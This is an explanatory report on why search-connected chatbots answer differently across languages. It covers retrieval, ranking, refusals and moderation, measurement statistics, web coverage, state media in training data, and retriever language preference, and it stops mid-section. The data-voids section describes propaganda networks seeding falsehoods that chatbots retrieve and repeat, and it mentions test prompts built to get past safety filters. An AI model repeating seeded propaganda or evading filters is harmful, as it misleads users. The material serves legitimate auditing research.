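# Language differences in what safety-tuned AI search shows its users

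## How a search-connected chatbot answers, and how a language gap is measured

A search-connected chatbot is a language model that retrieves web documents when asked a question and answers from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft and Perplexity all do this for at least some questions. Their developers also safety-tune the underlying models, which means training them to refuse harmful requests, reject false premises and handle sensitive subjects with care. Two people who ask the same thing in different languages may get different facts or sources, or one may get an answer and the other a refusal. A language gap is a measured difference of this kind. Language can affect nearly every stage between question and answer, and several common testing mistakes can make a gap appear where none exists.

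An invented example helps distinguish the stages. One woman asks a chatbot in English whether papaya-leaf tea cures malaria. Another asks in Swahili, "Je, chai ya majani ya mpapai inatibu malaria?" The right answer to both is that it doesn't, and that they should get tested and take proper antimalarial medicine. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, but *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025), a survey of search across languages, classes it as a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text and few tools or datasets for training and testing models.

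### From question to answer

The chatbot first turns the question into search queries. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question before sending it to an outside search provider, and it may send narrower queries after the first results come back. A question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at the molecule CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Google uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related searches that the model generates at once. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn produces separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

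The two women's results can start to differ at this step, because the chatbot doesn't always search in the query language, the language the user writes in. Peec AI, a company that analyses AI search, reported in February 2026 that 43% of ChatGPT's background searches for non-English prompts ran in English. For the Swahili question, this could help, because there is a great deal of sound English material on malaria, or hurt, if the most useful page is a Tanzanian clinic's advice in Swahili. Choosing the right search language is hard. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 search tasks whose clues were in at least two languages. Of the errors that could be classified, only 5.8% came from staying in the prompt's language or in English, while 22.2% came from switching to a wrong language and 37.8% from reaching only some of the languages needed.

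Next, a search engine matches the queries against its index, a stored catalogue of web pages. It can't return pages outside the index. Google, for example, requires a page to be in its index before its AI features can show it. The index may also belong to another company. OpenAI states that the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and universities may send queries to Microsoft's Bing. The Swahili speaker therefore depends on coverage, the amount of reliable, indexed material on a subject in a given language. If the index holds four Swahili pages on papaya leaves and malaria, and herbal-remedy sellers wrote three of them, her question is a data void, a query for which little reliable material exists, so unreliable pages fill the results.

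Search engines match text in two main ways. Keyword matching scores a page by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight; the standard formula is BM25. It is fast and its results are easy to explain, but as Goworek and colleagues point out, the query and the page must be in the same language. The Swahili question is a partial exception because "malaria" is spelled the same in Swahili and English. A keyword engine could therefore return English pages about malaria in general, but "mpapai", the papaya tree, would match none of them.

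The other way uses embeddings. A model converts the query into a list of numbers, a vector $q$, and each passage into a vector $d$, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

If training has placed "papaya leaf" and "majani ya mpapai" close together, a search using the Swahili question can return an English page that shares no words with it. This is cross-lingual retrieval, where the query and the document are in different languages. The older method is to translate the query or the documents and then match keywords, but the translation can change the meaning. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a test of multilingual search, uses the term "multilingual retrieval" only when relevant passages in several languages compete in one pool. Open web search is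 usually closer to multilingual retrieval in this sense.

The system then ranks the candidates. A quick first pass selects a manageable set, and a slower, more exact model re-orders the top of it. Ranking also uses signals other than the text, such as the links that point to a page and how recent the page is. When the same advice exists in English and in Swahili, one version has to rank above the other, and a retriever may have a language preference, which is a tendency to favour documents in one language over equally relevant ones in another.

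The system may also apply a source filter, which is any rule or ranking penalty that keeps certain sites out of what it retrieves or cites. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, describe how a chatbot can re-order search engine results by its own criteria, for example by raising domains it treats as trusted. If someone compiled the trusted health sites with English in mind, a good Swahili site could be left out even though no one had judged it bad.

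In retrieval-augmented generation, which Google also calls grounding, the system places the retrieved passages in the model's input beside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The Swahili speaker's answer may rest on English passages, so the model has to read in one language and write in another. Jang and colleagues isolated this step by giving a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same correct passage either in English or in the language of the question, across 12 languages. With the English passage, accuracy on non-English questions fell substantially, and the model answered in the user's language less often. Larger current models may well lose less, but the experiment shows that a gap can appear even when retrieval has found the right content. The answer's citations are one kind of credibility signal, which is anything that shows a system or a reader how far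 to trust a source, but a link to an English page is of little use to someone who can't read English.

Finally, the system may decline to answer, through either a trained refusal or a moderation layer. A trained refusal comes from the model itself, as a result of safety tuning. A moderation layer is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks, replaces or redirects an answer. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025), written for the non-profit AI Forensics, makes much the same distinction between moderating behaviour and moderating content. Outsiders can sometimes tell a trained refusal from a moderation layer, because trained refusals tend to vary with the wording of the prompt, whereas an outside layer tends to return one stock sentence. In Copilot's web page, Çetin and colleagues found a code block labelled "meta-disclaimer" in place of the one that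 normally held the answer. It contained a fixed text pointing to Bing.

The two mechanisms could fail separately on the malaria question. A model trained to reject false premises mainly with English examples might tell the first woman that the tea is no cure, but tell the second how to brew it. A filter built on English medical phrases might send the first woman to an official health site and let the Swahili question through. A classifier that handles Swahili poorly might also block a harmless question. The order of the stages can vary too. A filter can act on the prompt before any search or on the finished answer, and a model may search again partway through.

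The two women see only the final reply. If the Swahili answer recommends the tea, the cause could be a data void, a badly chosen search language, a source filter or weak safety tuning. The reply alone isn't enough to tell which, so finding the cause of a gap takes separate work from measuring it.

### Four kinds of gap

For any outcome that an answer either has or lacks, the language gap is the outcome rate in language $L$ minus the rate in English on matched questions, meaning questions with the same content in both languages:

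$$G_L=p_L-p_{\text{English}}$$

Suppose a chatbot refuses 18 of 200 health questions in Swahili and 6 of the same 200 in English. The refusal gap is 9% − 3%, or +6 percentage points. A gap of +6 points is bad for Swahili users if the outcome measured is a needless refusal, but good for them if it is a correct answer.

Researchers need to count four outcomes separately. A wrong answer contradicts the evidence, as when the chatbot says that the tea cures malaria. An incomplete answer is true but omits something important. For example, it might say the tea is no cure but not mention getting a test. To score completeness, researchers need a checklist of points that a full answer should contain. A refusal gives no answer. Finally, two answers may both be correct and complete but draw on different sources.

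The wrong-answer rate depends on whether refused questions are included in the total. For example, a chatbot might answer all 100 matched questions in English and get 10 wrong, but in Swahili refuse 30 and get 10 of the other 70 wrong. As a share of all questions, the wrong-answer rate is 10% in both languages, so there appears to be no gap. As a share of answered questions, the rate is still 10% in English but about 14% in Swahili. Both calculations are correct, but a study that reports only one can make the system look more or less consistent across languages than it is.

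Differences in sources call for another measure. A common one is the Jaccard overlap: the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in both together,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two answers that cite six pages each and share one have an overlap of 1/11, about 9%. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) measured this overlap for the web domains cited in response to 100 English shopping queries and their translations into five languages. A low overlap is not a fault in itself, since a health ministry's Swahili page may serve a Swahili speaker better than the American hospital site an English speaker gets.

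Kerche and colleagues measured properties of the sources instead. One is the share of news outlets that come from the country where the event happened, and the subtraction above can be applied to it. Another is the "effective number" of outlets, which is based on the probability that two outlets, picked at random from the answers to two different questions, are the same. The effective number is one divided by the average of that probability over all pairs of answers. A value of 100 means that the answers overlap as much as if the system drew evenly from a pool of 100 outlets.

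### What can produce a false gap

Subtraction cancels out any error that affects both languages equally. A false gap comes from an error that affects one language more than the other, or from chance.

Translation errors could explain part of a measured language gap. If a translator writes "papai", the fruit, in place of "mpapai", the tree, the chatbot may correctly answer the wrong question. Kerche and colleagues had a proficient speaker check 100 of their translated questions and found 97 accurate. If 3% of the questions are faulty, translation errors can shift the gap by at most 3 points. But their languages were Spanish, Portuguese and French. The share of bad translations could easily be larger for a low-resource language, and there is no way to tell how large unless a fluent reader checks them.

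A different mix of topics has the same effect without any mistranslation. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of sensitive questions and 2% of all others, whatever the language. If sensitive questions make up 10% of the English sample and 40% of the Swahili one, the refusal rates are 3.8% and 9.2%, a gap of 5.4 points with no language effect. Studies of real usage are open to this problem, and using matched questions removes it. Peec AI found that Turkish prompts triggered English searches most often, in 94% of cases, and Spanish ones least often, in 66%. But Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* reports that the prompts came from Peec AI's own platform data, so Turkish and Spanish users may have been asking about different things.

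Location is easy to confuse with language because the two usually travel together. OpenAI says that ChatGPT estimates a user's general location from the internet address and may use it in writing the search query; saved memories can change the query too. Someone who tests Swahili from Dar es Salaam and English from London has changed two things at once. Peec AI kept only prompts where the location matched the language, Polish from Poland and so on. This rules out the possibility that the English searches merely reflect users in English-speaking countries, but it leaves each language tied to its country. Kerche and colleagues pulled the two apart by crossing them, which gives four kinds of user:

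| Location | Question in English | Question in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the event | Tourist | Local |
| United States | Foreigner | Diaspora |

Comparing along a row changes only the language, comparing down a column changes only the location, and comparing along the diagonal changes both. Across the nine Latin American countries in the study, Google returned an effective 124 news outlets to foreigners and 76.5 to locals. Those two figures alone can't separate the effect of using Spanish from the effect of being in the country, so the results for the tourist and the diaspora user are needed too.

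A chatbot can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and its choice of sources is especially unstable. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.4 with web search, three times each. Repeated answers to the same question shared on average 17–18% of their cited webpages and 39% of their domains. A 15% overlap in cited webpages between English and Swahili answers would therefore be close to the overlap between repeated English answers. A fair test compares the overlap across languages with the overlap between repeated runs in one language.

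For rates, the usual remedy is to repeat each question and average the results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, asking everything twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. In that case, repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

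Many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. If the judge grades some languages less accurately than others, its errors look like the chatbot's. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time in both English and Swahili, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of the correct English answers and 15% of the correct Swahili ones. The measured accuracies are then 76% and 68%, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors. To guard against this, people can re-grade a sample of answers in every language. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this for English tests in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, and human and automatic scoring agreed on 98.7% of the 1,280 items reviewed, but an English figure like that does not carry over to Swahili.

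The last of these problems is testing a different version of a chatbot from the one the public uses. Most researchers send questions through a developer interface (an API), which is easy to automate, while the public uses an app or website with its own hidden instructions and filters. Wang and colleagues gave identical prompts to both versions of seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. The developer interface scored 3.4 points higher on average, and adjusting its settings did not reliably close the gap. They switched web search off, or for Gemini asked the model not to use it, so their result reflects the model and the instructions and filters around it, not search. Pu and colleagues left search on for GPT-5.4 and found that answers from ChatGPT and from the developer interface shared only 10.9% of webpages, well below the 17–18% for repeats within either one. Some other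 differences they found, such as which version was easier to read, reversed between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that unannounced updates can change a model even when its name stays the same.

The difference between the consumer product and the developer interface distorts a measured language gap only if it varies by language. If the consumer product were 3.4 points worse in every language, the gap would stay the same. But if, for instance, the product had a moderation layer that worked mainly in English, a test through the developer interface would miss a real gap in refusals or show one that users never encounter.

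### How large a difference has to be

Even a clean test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask, so a measured gap needs a margin of error. With $n_L$ questions in language $L$ and $n_E$ in English, the approximate 95% interval for the difference between the two rates is

$$(p_L-p_E)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_L(1-p_L)}{n_L}+\frac{p_E(1-p_E)}{n_E}}$$

With 200 questions in each language, the 6-point gap between the invented refusal rates of 9% and 3% has a margin of error of 4.6 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 10.6 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

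The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, so it overstates the margin of error for matched questions. If a chatbot refuses a question in English, it is more likely than average to refuse the same question in Swahili. Miller recommends taking the difference for each question and computing the margin from those differences. He compares two models on one test, but the arithmetic is the same for one model in two languages. If the chatbot refused five of the 200 questions in both languages, the margin would shrink from 4.6 points to 3.6.

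Repeating claims has the opposite and usually larger effect, making the interval too narrow. Audits of misinformation often take a few false claims and phrase each in many ways. Suppose the 200 questions are 20 claims in ten wordings each. If the chatbot refuses one wording of the papaya claim, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the ten answers carry much less information than ten answers about ten claims. The formula still counts all 200 answers as independent observations. With $m$ wordings per claim and a correlation $\rho$ between answers about the same claim, the margin should grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For ten wordings and a modest correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The margin of 4.6 points becomes 8.9, and the 6-point gap is no longer distinguishable from zero.

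Real tests show corrections of this size. Miller recalculated the margins of error for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was about three. One remedy is to estimate the margin by resampling whole claims rather than single answers, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does when comparing test results.

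*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the approximation behind the 1.96 is unreliable below a few hundred items. The problem is worse when refusals are rare, as they often are. If the chatbot refuses none of the English questions, the English term under the root is zero, as though the true rate were known exactly. Alternatives such as Newcombe's interval are more reliable in such cases.

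In CocoonBench, Zeng and colleagues gave each of 200 tasks to ten models in English, in Chinese and in a third language chosen to suit the task. The largest difference between a model's best and worst prompt language was 11.5 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which averaged 33.8% correct. This exceeds the margin of about 9 points that the formula gives for two rates near a third with 200 tasks each, and pairing the tasks would probably shrink that margin. But 11.5 points is the largest gap among ten models, with each model's best and worst languages picked after seeing the results, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the true one. No single prompt language was best for every model. The result is decent evidence that prompt language matters for some models, but much weaker evidence that the effect is as large as 11.5 points.

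## Coverage: what there is to find in each language

A chatbot can cite only pages that someone has written and a search engine has indexed. Two people who ask the same question in different languages may therefore get different answers even if the system treats both languages the same way. The difference depends on how much text is online in each language and who wrote it.

### How much of the web is in each language

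Nobody has a complete catalogue of the web, and published estimates of a language's share can differ more than tenfold. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives them away, is a sensible starting point because developers train many language models on its copies. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists each language's share of Common Crawl pages beside its number of speakers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts whole websites instead of pages, most recently in August 2026. The last two columns below come from *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) by the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI), a research group, which gives separate figures for the million most visited sites and for the whole web.

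| Language | Speakers (millions) | Common Crawl pages | Websites | Pages on the million most visited sites | Pages on the whole web (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.1% | 49.5% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.65% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
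| Polish | 40 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The number of web pages in a language poorly matches the number of people who speak it. Polish has about 29 times as many pages per speaker in Common Crawl as Arabic. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each account for about one page in a million.

The counts differ most for Chinese. OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) argues that surveys of popular websites go wrong by ignoring how many sites exist in several languages. But OBDILCI's own figure for the whole web comes from a model, with a margin of error of 20% either way, which assumes that a language with more speakers online will have more pages. The figure therefore can't show that the number of Chinese pages rises in step with the number of Chinese speakers, because the model comes close to assuming it. A chatbot depends on the part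 of the web that crawlers reach, so Common Crawl is probably the better guide, though a search engine's own index may hold a good deal that Common Crawl lacks.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* puts English at 18.5% of the world's speakers and Arabic at 4.1%. The counts in the table disagree, but in all of them English's share of the web is above its share of speakers and Arabic's is below, although the gap for Arabic in OBDILCI's whole-web count is within the margin of error.

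### Who wrote the pages

The amount of web text in a language does not determine how reliable that text is. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured one aspect of reliability, the share of pages that come from state media. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl made for training language models, for the web addresses of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, from the BBC to Russia's RT. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They then used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of such outlets, to separate editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. The table's last column is the product of the two before it.

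| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets | Controlled state media as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

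State media outlets supply only 0.2% of pages in Chinese and 1.0% in Russian, because both languages have so much other text. A high share isn't a fault in itself, since Māori speakers would find less on the web without their public broadcasters. "Controlled" describes how an outlet is run, and a controlled outlet can publish an accurate weather report. These shares are of all pages, including shops and recipes. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, counting only news pages would be a better measure, and the state's share of those would be higher.

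English has a similar problem. State media make up well under 1% of English pages, but controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers. Independent outlets did this far more than controlled ones. The exact figures depend on ratings by State Media Monitor, which moved the US agency that runs Voice of America into the controlled group in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

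Machine translation can also add many pages to a language that has few online, without adding any reporting by people who speak it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is a clear example. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, counts about 150 sites that together publish tens of thousands of articles a week. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, describe them as aggregators that mass-translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources.

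AI-written text, which may be accurate, doesn't appear to be most common in small languages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, with a higher share in English than in other languages. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. The evidence outside English is weaker because one of the two detectors caught only 15% of AI text in other languages, and the team used it only for English.

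### Data voids and the dispute over deliberate seeding

A language's share of the web is a poor guide to how much it has on any one question. Even a language with plenty of pages can have data voids, an idea Golebiewski and boyd developed in the study of search engines. English also has them, especially about events that never happened, because no reputable outlet has had a reason to write about them.

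In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. It attributed this to "LLM grooming", the planting of falsehoods online so that models absorb them in training or find them through search. Alyukov and colleagues think voids explain the citations better. Their argument runs roughly like this:

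1. A search-connected chatbot relies on the pages its search returns.
2. On widely reported subjects, those pages include sound reporting and debunkings, which the chatbot can use.
3. On very narrow claims, reputable outlets have published nothing, so most of what a search can find comes from the sites making the claim.
4. If seeding had worked, chatbots would cite the Pravda network on prompts of every kind. If voids are the cause, they would cite it mainly on narrow ones.
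5. Chatbots cite it almost only on narrow ones.

To test this, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and five used details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They used the public web versions, with four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

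Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The Pravda network was cited in 34 answers, or 8%, almost all of them from Copilot. Of these 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were responses to questions modelled on Pravda stories, and none were responses to questions about the well-known claims. Four of the 34 used the Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the others warned the reader in some way, but about a third of them presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports".

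The pattern is clear, but the 416 answers carry little more information than 52 would, one for each pairing of a chatbot with a question. This is because instances of the same chatbot nearly always agreed with one another. For three of the four chatbots, instances gave different verdicts on a claim in only 3–4% of cases. Also, only three of the questions were about well-known claims.

All the questions were also in English, in both Bern and Manchester, because English is the Pravda network's main language. Applying the result to other languages is a plausible inference, since a language with fewer pages should have more voids. Sadeghi reports that tests by the Times of London and the Nordic Observatory for Digital Media and Information Disorder found chatbots especially prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and attributes this to a shortage of reliable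 content. That explanation fits Gaelic, but it fits Swedish and Norwegian less well because both have large independent public broadcasters. Those two languages more likely lack coverage of the particular Russian claims. If NewsGuard's own tests are accurate, chatbots also did worse with news in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, so having many web pages in a language doesn't protect its users either.

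Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, accepts that voids matter but argues that propagandists fill them deliberately. The best example is Jepp Hansen. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that it had killed a Danish F-16 instructor of that name. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Searches for the name had previously led only to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so anyone who looked up the instructor found the fabrication. Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated it as fact. A propagandist who invents a name therefore creates a new void and, for a while, supplies all the information in it.

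The weak step in Alyukov and colleagues' argument is the fourth premise, that successful seeding would show up everywhere. They concede that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them, and a network targeting voids would concentrate on obscure ones. However, a network that translates everything will also publish some stories that nobody else has covered, and chatbots will cite those. Seeding would then produce citations on narrow prompts and few elsewhere, which is the pattern the argument treats as evidence against it.

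The two sides' explanations are compatible, since voids explain where the citations occur and seeding helps explain what fills the voids. The two sides still disagree about how common the problem is, and the lower figure has better support. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, and Alyukov and colleagues object that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a data feed for blocking false claims. Sadeghi's own evidence favours filling the voids as a remedy. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites.

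### State media in training data

The test in Manchester and Bern recorded what chatbots said and cited on one day, but it couldn't show what their models had learned in training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) examines that question in six studies, most of them about China.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* searched for Chinese state text in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from web crawls. It looked for documents that shared five-word sequences with 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset, matched closely enough to count. That was about 41 times the rate for documents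 from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They Learn From* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were ordinary web pages that had copied or reused the text. Since matching documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese pages, those known sites account for about 0.2%, the same share that Li and colleagues found by looking for state media addresses. The datasets and definitions differ, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that counting state media sites misses most of the state's text, at least in Chinese.

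Researchers found evidence that commercial models had trained on state media text. When they gave the models the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, the models completed it 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

Waight and colleagues tested whether state-coordinated articles change a model's answers by giving an open model, Llama-2-13b, additional training on them. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, against the 50% expected if the training had no effect. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general Chinese web text. The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

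The commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions the result was close to chance, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese. A final study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. Models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was freest.

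The retraining experiment is the only part that establishes cause, and it probably overstates the size of the effect in a commercial model. Articles concentrated at the end of training probably influence a model more than the same articles scattered through trillions of words. The 37-country result is a correlation, as the researchers stress, and countries without a free press may also differ from others in other ways. Together, though, the studies make a strong case that state text reaches models and changes their output. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old, but the team has repeated the work on current models, and UC San Diego reports that the results hold.

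All of this can happen without anyone trying to influence a chatbot. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says the findings are not evidence that these governments control their media with chatbots in mind. However, the findings do give governments a reason to start doing so.

### How thin coverage acts twice

The same shortage of good pages affects a chatbot both when developers train it and when it searches. Training material is, if anything, more lopsided than the web. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, English makes up 57.4% of the volume, Chinese 1.0% and Arabic 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Developers rarely publish what they train on, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had open models generate text at random and used the mix of languages in that text as a rough guide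 to their training data. The estimates leaned heavily towards English.

Models tend to handle a language better when more of the web is written in it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into another language and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. Scores rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86. Low-resource languages scored much lower, though the gap is shrinking with each new generation of models.

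Li and colleagues tested how search results affect answers by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They gave the models articles either from the state media of the country whose language the question was in, or from a pool covering all the claimants. The single-country condition resembles searching in a language where one government dominates the available sources. Every model's answers differed more between languages in that condition than with the pooled articles. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are no longer current.

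State media also lowered the models' factual scores in 8 of 16 settings and raised them in 2, while Wikipedia articles raised them in 7 of 8. This contrast is less impressive because the researchers scored an answer as factual if it agreed with Wikipedia, which gave an obvious advantage to models that had just read Wikipedia.

Training and search can make up for each other's failures. A model that learned from English medical text that papaya-leaf tea doesn't cure malaria may reject a Swahili page that recommends it. The protection is weakest when both fail on the same questions. If $R$ means that search returns misleading pages and $M$ means that the model fails to recognise them as misleading, then

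$$P(\text{misled})=P(R)\times P(M\mid R)$$

Suppose search misleads on 20% of questions in some language, the model's own knowledge is wrong on 20%, and the chatbot misleads its user only when both fail. If the two failures are unrelated, that happens on 4% of questions. If the same missing pages cause both, the figure approaches 20%. Search can also improve sooner than the model's knowledge. If a health ministry publishes a good Swahili page, search results can improve as soon as a search engine indexes it, but the page can't affect what the model knows until a developer trains on it.

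Searching in English to get round thin coverage could make matters worse for some political questions. Peec AI's figures suggest that ChatGPT often searches in English for non-English prompts. In the territorial test, the differences between languages were largest when models read a country's English-language state media, which it aims at foreigners, rather than what it publishes for its own citizens. In the part of the collection that Li and colleagues examined, Russia's controlled outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukraine's had 4,066. The two sides were much closer in Russian and Ukrainian, with about 31,000 and 18,000 articles. Real search results in English would also include the BBC, Reuters and many others, so users would not see anything like a fifty-to-one ratio on Crimea, but they might on a narrower dispute that those other outlets have ignored.

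## Language preference in retrieval and ranking

A good Swahili page on malaria helps Swahili speakers only if the search system ranks it high enough for the chatbot to read it. If an English page gives the same advice, the search system's language preference can determine which page ranks higher.

Embeddings carry some information about a text's language as well as its meaning, so a page and its exact translation can get different vectors and rank differently in the same search. This probably comes in part from training. A retriever learns from pairs of queries and relevant passages. When both halves of each pair are in the same language, it can learn to treat a shared language as a sign of relevance. It is less likely to learn this when many pairs cross languages. Keyword matching favours the query language regardless of how the retriever was trained.

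A retriever may favour the query language, a dominant language such as English, or both. Both tendencies favour English documents when someone searches in English, but when someone searches in Swahili, the first favours Swahili documents and the second favours English ones.

### How far a page climbs after translation

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, proposed a measure called MultiLingualRankShift. The idea is to change a page's language, leave its content alone and see whether it rises in the ranking. It works as follows:

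1. Retrieve a ranked list of pages in several languages and record each page's rank, $r_d$.
2. Translate every page that isn't in the query language into the query language.
3. Rank the pages again for the same query and record the new rank, $r'_d$.
4. Add up the places that the translated pages gained, counting any fall as zero, and divide by the most they could have gained.

For one query, with both sums running over the translated pages, the score is

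$$\text{MLRS}_q=100\times\frac{\sum_d \max(r_d-r'_d,\,0)}{\sum_d (r_d-1)}$$

The overall score is the average across queries. Here is an invented example with five pages for the Swahili question about papaya-leaf tea:

| Page | Original language | First rank | New rank | Places gained | Most it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swahili | 1 | 4 | not counted | not counted |
| B | English | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
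| C | Swahili | 3 | 5 | not counted | not counted |
| D | English | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| E | French | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The translated pages gained 5 of a possible 8 places, so the score is 62.5. Page D may have been the best answer all along, but the retriever ranked it fourth when it was in English. To test the retriever's preference for another language, Park and Lee translated the same foreign pages into that language instead.

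The measure counts rises and ignores falls, so pure noise also produces a positive score. If the foreign pages are spread evenly through a long list, shuffling the list at random gives a score of about 33. Many of Park and Lee's scores for Korean and Chinese pages are between 33 and 36, which is hard to distinguish from no preference.

Park and Lee ran the test on about 2,800 general-knowledge questions in eight languages, using Wikipedia as the search collection. For English queries, the search strongly favoured English pages. For most other query languages, translating a page into English raised its rank more than translating it into the user's own language, which looks like a built-in preference for English.

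Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), who include both creators of the original measure, dispute this reading in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*. They point out that the questions came from an English dataset. English Wikipedia contained the correct passage for 73% of them, while none of the six other editions they list contained it for more than 1.4%. English pages also fill more of the candidate list because there are more of them. Some questions concern a particular place, such as when Hong Kong returned to China, which favours pages in the local language.

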